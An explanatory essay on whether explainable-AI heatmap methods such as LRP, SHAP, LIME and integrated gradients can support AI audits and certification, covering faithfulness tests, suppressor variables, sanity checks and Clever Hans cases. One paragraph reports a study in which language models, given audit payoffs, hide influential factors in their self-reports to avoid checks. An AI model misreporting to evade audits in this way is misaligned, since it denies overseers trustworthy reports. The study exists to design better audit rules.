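# Can explainable AI methods support audits and certification?

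## What the 2021 white paper asked, and how a relevance heatmap is computed

Explainable AI is a branch of machine learning research that develops methods for describing, in terms a person can follow, how a trained model arrives at its outputs. It interests people outside research because companies now build neural networks into driver assistance systems, medical software and border controls, and somebody has to decide whether those products are fit for use. Three German institutions held a workshop on auditing AI in October 2020: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency; the TÜV Association, whose members are testing companies; and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute in Berlin. In May 2021 they published the resulting white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, by Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues.

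An audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated requirements. The provider (the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market) may have its own staff or outsiders carry it out. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system meets the requirements of a standard or scheme. The two make different demands on an explanation method. Auditors can benefit from a method that is right only some of the time, because they can check each lead it gives them, but most of the customers and authorities who receive a certificate will never see the work behind it.

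Examiners can check ordinary software, up to a point, because people wrote it. They can open the source code, find the line that implements a requirement and ask the programmer why it is there. A neural network's code only specifies a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers used in that arithmetic, which a training algorithm sets from data. There are often more than 100 million of them, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "stop for pedestrians", so an examiner can't look the rule up. Design documents are not much help either, because developers, according to Berghoff and colleagues, choose the settings of a training run by intuition and experience, and start again until the results are good enough. The remaining options are testing, which covers a small fraction of the possible inputs, and formal verification,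 a mathematical proof that no input within some range can produce a forbidden output. In 2021, proof techniques could give full guarantees only for small and medium networks.

Post-hoc explanation is an attempt to get round this. It means any account of a model's decision computed after training, without changing the model. In the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) separate global explanations, which characterise the model as a whole, from local ones, which concern one decision about one input. A global method might construct the input that the model scores as most horse-like, but this reveals little about why the model classified a particular photograph as a horse. For that question, researchers mostly use feature attribution, which gives every input feature a score, positive if the feature counted towards the decision and negative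 if it counted against it. In an image the features are pixels, and software draws their scores as colours over the picture to produce a heatmap, also known as a saliency map.

### Three families of methods

Berghoff and colleagues give explanation methods less than two pages. They sort the local ones into three families and name a drawback for each.

Perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest of them, covers one patch of the image with grey, records how far the score falls, and moves to the next patch. Gradients measure the effect of infinitesimally small changes. Except for gradients, these methods need a lot of computation because the model has to run again for every change. The more serious criticism is that their reliability is limited, since the results depend heavily on the choice of perturbation. A photograph with a grey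 square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to the square may not be a good guide to its response to the intact photograph. Gradients have another problem in very deep networks, where they fluctuate almost like white noise.

Surrogate-based methods query the model on many inputs and fit a simpler, readable model to the outputs. LIME, the best-known example, typically fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input and uses its coefficients as the relevance scores. The explanation depends on how the analyst samples the queries and fits the simpler model, and this approach also takes a lot of computation. SHAP, which Samek and colleagues treat as related to occlusion, estimates each feature's average effect on the output over many combinations of present and absent features.

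Structure-based methods start from the network's output and pass relevance back through the layers to the input. The white paper's example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP requires access to the network's internal structure, but according to Berghoff and colleagues, it needs much less computation than the other families of methods, and its explanations "score better under a range of criteria".

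The claim about computation is plausible. When Samek and colleagues timed three methods on VGG-16, a standard image network, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, integrated gradients produced 5.8, and occlusion produced 2.4. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one.

The claim about LRP's superior quality rests on one study. Wojciech Samek of Fraunhofer HHI co-authored that study, the white paper that cites it, and the paper that introduced LRP. The study, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), used computer-generated pictures of three to ten coloured solids on a grey plane. Each picture came with a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A network that answers correctly has presumably looked at the sphere, so the researchers measured how much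 of each heatmap's relevance fell on it. LRP put 85% there on average. Leaving aside a close variant of LRP, the next best method was integrated gradients with 71%. Grad-CAM, a method based on the gradients in the last convolutional layer, came last with 9%.

This is a sensible experiment, and Arras and colleagues are open about its limits, but it does not support the sentence that cites it. The ten methods compared did not include LIME, SHAP or occlusion, so the study does not cover the surrogate family and covers the perturbation family only through gradients. The range of criteria consists of two measures of overlap with the right objects, applied to several definitions of which objects are the right ones. Integrated gradients did as well as LRP on the loosest definition, under which any object in the scene counts. Arras and colleagues also tuned every method on the benchmark itself and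 reported its best variant, while noting that in ordinary use nobody has such a benchmark to tune against. If a manufacturer brought this kind of evidence to a testing company, the company would probably ask for an independent replication.

### What the white paper left open

Berghoff and colleagues list three open issues for explanation methods. The first is that people may be unable to read the inputs. A heatmap over a photograph works because the viewer recognises what is in the photograph, but the same scores over raw sensor values may be meaningless. The second is that areas of the input can interact, which a heatmap doesn't show because it scores each pixel separately. Suppose one network responds to a wheel only when there is a handlebar above it, and another responds to either on its own. Both could produce a heatmap with the wheel and handlebar highlighted, and a viewer could not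 tell from it which network was which. The third is how to build explanations into training, without human involvement, so that they improve the model.

Surprisingly for a paper about audits, the list omits whether the heatmap matches what the network computed, which an auditor would surely ask first. The white paper raises doubts of this kind about perturbation and surrogate methods, but not about LRP. It mentions in LRP's favour that the method has exposed image classifiers that relied on copyright tags.

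Chapters 3 and 4 of the white paper, on open problems and priorities, discuss white-box access, which means access to a model's parameters and internal activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Berghoff and colleagues expect such access, throughout the system's life cycle, to improve auditability, but they note that it conflicts with the provider's interest in its intellectual property. LRP requires white-box access. For auditors who lack it, they suggest that substitute models and data might help in some cases, such as preparing attacks on the system. This seems unlikely to work for explanations, since a heatmap of a substitute model explains only the substitute. Auditors can still use occlusion, which Samek and colleagues point out works even on a model that is reachable only through an online server. Without white-box access, then, auditors are limited to the families of methods that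 the white paper considers slower and less dependable.

The same two chapters give post-hoc explanation a fairly small role. They present interpretation methods as a way to find poisoned examples in training data. For better interpretability, the authors look to hybrid models with human knowledge built in, and to simpler models generally. Elsewhere, they list development processes, prior experience, testing and formal methods as examples of possible evidence for arguing that a system is safe, but they do not list explanations.

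A year later the same institutions published a sequel with the same main title, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* by Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022). By then the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, which would impose requirements on high-risk systems. To track whether audit methods would be ready in time, Berghoff and colleagues proposed a Certification Readiness Matrix. Its rows cover a system's surroundings and the phases of its life cycle, its columns are seven technical aspects, and each cell holds a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable). Traceability and risk management scored highest, since auditors can largely reuse their existing methods for other software. Most of the remaining work was in security, safety, robustness and interpretability, and Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs to full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

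The scores deserve little weight. The authors based them on their own experience and intuition, because they had not yet worked out what a system must show to earn a given score, and they warn readers not to overrate them. Each cell also records the best result from any of ten workshop talks, so the matrix shows what was possible in at least one case rather than what is typical of products. One of those talks approached interpretability through a small model, a lane-keeping system whose control network has only 19 neurons, few enough for researchers to work out the role of each. Another, on biometric systems, was more relevant to heatmaps. It proposed that audit schemes add "feature checks", in which the examiner checks the features behind a classification to make sure that irrelevant ones, such as the background, have no influence.

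### How LRP divides up a score

To do that kind of feature check, the examiner would need to know where the numbers in a heatmap come from. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. First, the network processes the picture in an ordinary forward pass, and the software stores the activation (the output value) of every neuron. The software then treats the output score, say the score for "horse", as the total relevance and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels.

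At every neuron the software has to split the neuron's relevance among the inputs to that neuron. The basic rule splits it in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j in the layer above, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The fraction is neuron i's share of the total input to j, and the outer sum adds up these shares over all the neurons that i feeds. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this the simple rule, or LRP-0, and treats the other rules as more or less variations on it.

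Because the shares at each neuron add up to one, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output score. Samek and colleagues compare this conservation to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out. In real networks, conservation holds only approximately because most neurons add a constant, called a bias, to their inputs, and the bias also receives a share of the relevance. If 4 of the 10 units flowing into a neuron come from its bias, only 60% of its relevance passes to the layer below.

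A network small enough to do by hand shows the rest. It has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and no biases. Its two hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1
- output = 2·h1 + h2 = 7

The output of 7 is the sum of 6 from h1 and 1 from h2, so these are the relevances of the two hidden neurons. At h1, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed 1, so the relevance of 6 splits in proportion into 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. At h2, the contributions were 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the relevance of 1 splits into 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. The total relevance is 6 for x1 and 1 for x2.

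Another popular rule counts only positive contributions. Nothing changes at h1. At h2, the rule ignores x2's negative contribution, so x1 receives the whole relevance of 1. The final scores are 5 and 2.

Both results add up to 7, and both are correct applications of LRP. They differ by a factor of two on x2 because x2 raises h1 and lowers h2, and the positive-only rule ignores the second effect. If x2 were a feature that the model is not supposed to use, an auditor would see 14% of the decision attributed to it in one heatmap and 29% in the other. Other methods give still different answers for the same network and input. The table includes Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, and LRP-γ, a compromise rule that gives positive contributions extra weight without discarding the negative ones. For Shapley values and occlusion, an absent input counts as zero.

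| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Shapley values | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, define it as a set of constraints, chiefly conservation, and note that different solutions can satisfy them. They add that satisfying the constraints does not guarantee a meaningful interpretation, and give an example of a decomposition that conserves relevance but assigns every input relevance of the same sign.

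### Choosing among the rules

The main problem with the basic rule is that it is unstable. When a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, say 10 and −9.9, the rule divides by 0.1 and multiplies the neuron's relevance by 100 for one input and by −99 for the other. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but the constant absorbs some relevance. Researchers therefore often use different rules in different layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes such mixtures as more faithful in experiments than any single rule.

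There is no settled view on which LRP rule to use in which layer. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-γ for the lower convolutional layers, while the 2026 taxonomy assigns it to the upper layers. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) advises starting with a default set of rules and, if the heatmaps are unsatisfactory, trying others and keeping whichever does best on a quality test. In the benchmark study by Arras and colleagues, the positive-only rule in all hidden layers with a special rule for the pixels worked best, and mixtures of rules were at best about as good. The ε-rule in every layer "performed very poorly", though it had worked well on text. An auditor therefore learns little from a provider's statement that it examined its model with LRP unless the provider also says which rule it used in each layer and how it chose them.

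The model's design matters as well. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends applying LRP to types of network on which it has worked before, keeping the number of fully connected layers low, and forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. A provider could follow that advice only by designing the product around the explanation method. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a newer version meant to remove this dependence on architecture. It passes relevance through the graph of elementary operations that frameworks such as PyTorch already record to compute gradients. The paper's subtitle describes the method as model-agnostic. DynamicLRP still does not solve the trade-secret problem, because whoever runs it needs the graph, which is the inside of the model.

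According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that has no influence on the output. In the toy network, for example, we can add a third input, x3 = 1, and two new hidden neurons that copy it. If the output adds one copy and subtracts the other, they cancel, and the output stays at 7 whatever value x3 takes. The basic rule gives x3 a relevance of zero. The positive-only rule ignores the subtracted copy, counts contributions of 6, 1 and 1 at the output, and gives x3 one eighth of the total, or 0.875. On a heatmap, that pixel would be faintly highlighted, and an examiner doing a feature check would wrongly record that the model uses it.

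## Does a heatmap show what the model used?

The network's output in the last example does not depend on x3, but the heatmap attributes an eighth of the decision to it. This is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. For example, if a network recognises horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap highlights the tag, even though highlighting the horse would look more plausible.

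Examiners need a heatmap that shows what the model used, but they can't identify one by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a simple edge detector over a few photographs. An edge detector uses no model or training data, but its output closely resembled the heatmaps that some popular methods produced for a trained network.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may not show whether a feature carries any information about the thing the model predicts, because that depends on the data.

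### Suppressor variables

Suppose one sensor reading, x1, is a signal plus noise, and a second reading, x2, is the noise alone. The model computes x1 − x2, which recovers the signal. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, then x1 is 5, x2 is 2 and the output is 3. In a linear model, each input contributes its weight times its value, so LRP's basic rule assigns x1 a score of 5 and x2 a score of −2. Shapley values and occlusion give the same scores when zero stands for an absent input.

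But x2 alone gives no information about the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. It is independent of the target but improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model would then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who knew that age doesn't affect the disease might see a high score for age and wrongly reject the model.

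Several of these researchers work at Germany's national metrology institute, and they object that nobody has defined what the scores measure. They propose a minimum condition, the statistical association property, which requires that a feature receive a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people who check a model against expert knowledge, or look for confounding, assume this property holds. LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all lack it. In a hiring model, a high score for the applicant's sex could mean that the model exploits sex, or that it removes the influence of sex from some other feature, and one cannot tell which from the score.

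The usual faithfulness tests don't detect this problem. They delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's performance falls. Deleting x2 does lower performance, so a method that gives x2 a high score passes. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should reverse their order of work by first establishing what a particular user needs to know, then stating it as a formal problem, and only then designing a method and validating it on data with known answers. One existing method, Pattern, relates a linear model to each input separately, and it correctly gives suppressors a score of zero.

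The model does use x2. Changing x2 from 2 to 0 while leaving x1 alone raises the output from 3 to 5, so an explanation that gave x2 a score of zero would be unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they doubt that "using a feature" is a clear idea. The example gives them some support. If the noise rises from 2 to 4 while the signal stays the same, x1 becomes 7, x2 becomes 4, and the output is still 3, but the scores change to 7 and −4.

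The reply seems right about faithfulness, and Haufe and colleagues seem right about quality control. A score of −2 correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it is a poor reason to fail the model. An examiner needs to know how the data came about to judge whether the model's use of x2 is legitimate, which no heatmap shows. How often this matters is unclear. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between domains.

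LRP's positive-only rule gives x2 a score of zero only because the noise in this example is positive. If the noise is −2 instead of 2, x1 is 1 and x2 is −2, and their contributions to the output are 1 and 2. The rule then assigns two thirds of the decision to x2, which carries no information.

### Randomisation tests and the reply

Even faithfulness to the model is hard to check, because nobody has the correct heatmap to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested a weaker requirement. A heatmap that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In their parameter randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In their label randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more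 than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. The result for integrated gradients depended on how similarity was measured. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, viewers could still make out a bird in the heatmap, and the absolute values of the scores were still correlated with the originals. The correlation between signed scores, however, fell to zero almost immediately.

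*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to LRP and related methods, and most LRP-type rules also did badly. Randomising the last layer, which decides between classes, barely changed their heatmaps. Even without random weights, the positive-only rule produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on one photograph. The paper also reported a bug in the earlier code that had exaggerated Guided Backpropagation's failure in the early layers, though the method still failed in the later ones.

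This happens because the positive-only rule makes every share positive, and repeated mixing in positive shares wipes out differences. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.016 to 49.984 after five. If it all starts on the right, the result is the mirror image, which after five layers is practically the same. The choice between cat and dog affects only the starting point, so by then it has practically no effect on the result. With the basic rule, shares can be negative. If they are 150% and −50%, for example, the gap between left and right doubles at every layer.

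Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in scale. They tested this on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, by propagating pairs of random relevance vectors from near the output toward the input and measuring how closely they aligned. For nearly all the rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. The exceptions were LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input. Mixing LRP rules helped only partly in VGG-16, where the later layers could brighten or dim whole regions of the heatmap but could not change the details within them, and the problem remained in ResNet-50.

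This poses a problem for the study by Arras and colleagues, in which the positive-only rule did best. But that study's heatmaps picked out the object each question was about, so the convergence can't always be complete.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), the reply from Samek's group, first argues that the test rewards noise. A method scores well when the two heatmaps have low similarity, and two maps of random noise have almost none. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they score well for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

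Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, random or not, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the model's outputs remained correlated with the original outputs after they randomised a layer. Their preferred test replaces the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and tracks the fall in the model's score. On this test, several LRP variants clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients.

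Binder and colleagues make good objections to using the randomisation test to rank heatmap methods, though they accept it as a yes-or-no check that a heatmap responds to the model at all. Their objections do less to answer the case of the cat and the spaniel, in which nobody randomised anything. Shared lower layers may explain why both heatmaps leave the same background blank, but hardly explain why the two agree everywhere else. The blurring test has a weakness as well, since Guided Backpropagation also did well on it. Blurring an object's outline probably hurts any classifier, so a heatmap that traces outlines could score highly whatever the network had learned. Binder and colleagues note that blurred images are partly implausible and that other modifications would give other results.

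Later work has mostly confirmed the behaviour and debated what it means. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation, which fits the account by Sixt and colleagues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that LRP-type heatmaps can look nearly the same after randomisation, and proposes that they show the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. If that is correct, the numbers in such a heatmap don't mean what the conservation rule suggests. A provider who relies on LRP could at least run the yes-or-no check on its own network with its own mixture of rules, and compare heatmaps for two classes.

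### The impossibility theorem

The arguments so far concern particular methods, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the same score as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually see as a strength.

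The theorem concerns how a model's output responds when one feature moves a little from its present value. It also requires a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as moderately sized neural networks do, and a baseline that puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. Under these conditions, a person who sees only the scores can't be sure of answering better than by random guessing. More exactly, for any procedure that turns scores into verdicts, the worst-case sensitivity (the rate of correct positive verdicts) and the worst-case specificity (the rate of correct negative verdicts) add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

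A model with a single feature shows why. If the feature is 10 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to be f(10) − f(0). Suppose the output rises from 0 to 5 and stays flat while the feature is between 8 and 12. The score is 5, even though small changes to the feature have no effect. Now suppose the output starts at 5, dips, and is rising steeply through 5 again when the feature reaches 10. Small changes then have a large effect, but the score is 0. The score combines the model's behavior near the input with its behavior far away, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

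This is a worst-case result, and the methods could do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image features were single pixels, and examiners seldom ask about single pixels.

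LRP falls outside the theorem because it divides up the output itself, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sets out, and not the difference from a baseline. The two amounts are equal in a ReLU network without biases if the baseline is an all-zero input, since the network outputs zero there. But doubling such a network's input always doubles its output, which rules out the function shapes that the proof relies on. Biases make those shapes possible, but then the relevance scores no longer add up to the required difference in general. LRP can still fail at the kind of task the theorem is about, as the positive-only rule did when it gave credit to x3.

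Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task and then query the model directly. For example, an examiner can find out whether a watermark matters by changing it and seeing how the output changes. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the examiner wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect a single such feature 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten pixels examined together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. That many queries is practical for most image classifiers, and the method doesn't require white-box access. But the examiner has to name the suspect feature in advance.

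### Disagreement between methods

People who skip this step and run several attribution methods usually get different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which named the phenomenon, reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into such disagreements in their day-to-day work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking of features and 0 means no relation.

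*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also presents the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that such disagreement is unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't show this because it concerns what users can infer from methods of one type. The methods may simply disagree because they compute different quantities, as they did in the table for the two-input network. Two explanations can differ and both be faithful if one gives the effect of removing a feature and the other gives the feature's share of a sum.

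Heatmaps can also disagree when the method stays the same and the network changes. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared equally good networks that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.52. The networks may have reached the same accuracy in different ways, in which case faithful heatmaps would differ too. Without an independent measure of faithfulness, nobody can tell whether the disagreement comes from the networks or from a fault in the method.

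### Attempts to measure faithfulness in 2026

One approach is to test explanation methods on data for which the right answer is known. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on three generated classification tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. Katakam's own method, which filters out gradient directions that are rare in the training data, had the best rank correlation with the true importances on all three tasks. However, LIME was better at picking out the top features on the linear task (0.915 against 0.895), and SHAP was better by 0.001 on another. When the features interacted, LIME did much worse, putting 63% of its total score on features that were pure noise, compared with 50% for SHAP and 40% for Katakam's method.

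Katakam removed the top-ranked features from two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults, then retrained the network and recorded the loss of accuracy. The five methods were nearly tied. Integrated gradients led on one dataset, where Katakam's method came last, and LIME led on the other, where Katakam's method came third.

The benchmark is flawed because its correct answers come from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with deliberately noisy labels, so they had presumably memorised some of the noise. Part of the score on the noise features may therefore accurately reflect what the flawed networks learned.

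Many methods, and many tests of them, also feed the model inputs that could never occur. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that flag malicious network traffic. LIME perturbs traffic records at random, which can produce a record whose average packet size exceeds its maximum. Two classifiers could agree on all possible traffic and still receive different explanations, because they differ on impossible traffic. The researchers wrote versions of four methods that avoid impossible records as far as each method allows, and compared them with the standard versions on four datasets.

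In six of the twelve LIME comparisons, standard LIME had looked perfectly repeatable, naming the same top features on every run. With realistic records the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575. In five of the twelve, the correlation that served as the faithfulness score changed sign. For the neural networks, the ranking of methods changed too:

| Method | Faithfulness, standard version | Faithfulness, rule-respecting version |
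|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

The new version of LIME changed both how it samples records and how it repairs them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, anyone who used the standard scores to choose a method would have ranked integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in the wrong order for realistic traffic.

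A faithfulness score can also fail for simpler reasons. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that averages robustness and fidelity into a Trust Score. Robustness measures how little an explanation changes when the auditor adds noise to the input. Fidelity is supposed to measure whether the explanation's top features matter to the model. They tried the audit with SHAP and LIME on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, and the scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.871.

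The fidelity formula is one minus the relative change in the prediction after the auditor removes the top features. If removing them changes nothing, fidelity is 1. If it cuts the prediction from 0.8 to 0.2, fidelity is 0.25. Fidelity is therefore higher when the top features matter less, which is the opposite of what the text describes and what an auditor would want. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value of 0.984 for LIME's top three features as a sign that these features are important, but by their formula it means that removing them hardly affected the prediction. The robustness half of the score is also flawed, because an explanation that never changes gets the maximum score even if it is uninformative. For one model, SHAP returned zero for every feature on some inputs, yet SHAP's robustness on that model was 0.978, the highest for any unregularised model. A Trust Score from this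 audit shouldn't reassure anyone until Ralinirina and colleagues correct the formula.

One can also ask a language model which parts of the input influenced its answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, check such reports much as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. The model gives each factor, such as a job applicant's race or punctuality, a number between 0 and 1. The checker then replaces one factor at a time, by default three times each, and counts how often the answer changes. The penalty grows with the gap between the reported number and this frequency.

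Checks cost money, but Zhang and colleagues show that limiting them to the factors a model reports as important gives the model an incentive to hide those factors. Three trials give a noisy estimate, so even an honest report incurs some penalty on average, whereas a model that reports zero for everything is never checked and never penalized. Reserving part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report addresses this problem. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between suppressing and reporting truthfully as the checking rule changed. This shows that the models can follow a stated incentive, but not how honest their reports are when nobody mentions a payoff. The method also misses factors that matter only in combination, because it changes one factor at a time.

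## Do explanations reveal faults that nobody had listed?

Querying a model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, works once the examiner suspects a particular fault. Faults that nobody has listed are harder to find, and auditors most need help with these because a competent provider will already have tested for the obvious ones.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known case in favour of heatmaps concerns Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model reaches correct answers for the wrong reason. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher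 vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of local image patterns to a linear model. They scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a bottom corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. To check this, the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified it as a horse. The benchmark had been in wide use for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

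Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the links, and have a person look at each group.

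The estimate in step 4 uses the matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. If the heatmaps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues of L are zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, which make those eigenvalues small rather than zero, so the analyst looks for the point where the eigenvalues jump.

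The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped clearly after the third and fourth, and the heatmaps formed four groups: horses with riders, tags in portrait pictures, tags in landscape pictures, and hurdles and other riding scenery. For the raw photographs, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. Clustering the photographs without the heatmaps would therefore probably not have exposed the tag.

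However, the researchers had already found the tag by inspecting heatmaps by hand before they ran SpRAy. SpRAy did reveal a new fault in the neural network. This network only accepts square pictures, so the software pads other pictures by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding is mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

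People used heatmaps to find two faults that nobody had listed, and experiments on the models confirmed both. The study can't show how many faults the heatmaps missed, because nobody has a full list. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, which works for a tag that always sits in the same corner but probably not for one that moves around.

### Faults planted on purpose

To measure how often a method misses a fault, researchers usually plant one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds on pictures to which they had added a misleading signal. In one case, the signal was a hospital tag pasted onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. The others were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding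 the signal to a clean picture switched the model's answer to the class paired with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They tested four attribution methods, but not LRP: gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. When a picture contained the tag, the faulty models' heatmaps highlighted it, but so did the fault-free models' heatmaps. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the tag, the faulty dog-breed models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, and the fault-free models between 0.73 and 0.81. With plain gradients, the fault-free model scored higher than the faulty one. An auditor who took the highlighted tag as proof of a fault would therefore have failed a fault-free model. None of the methods was reliable with the blurred background.

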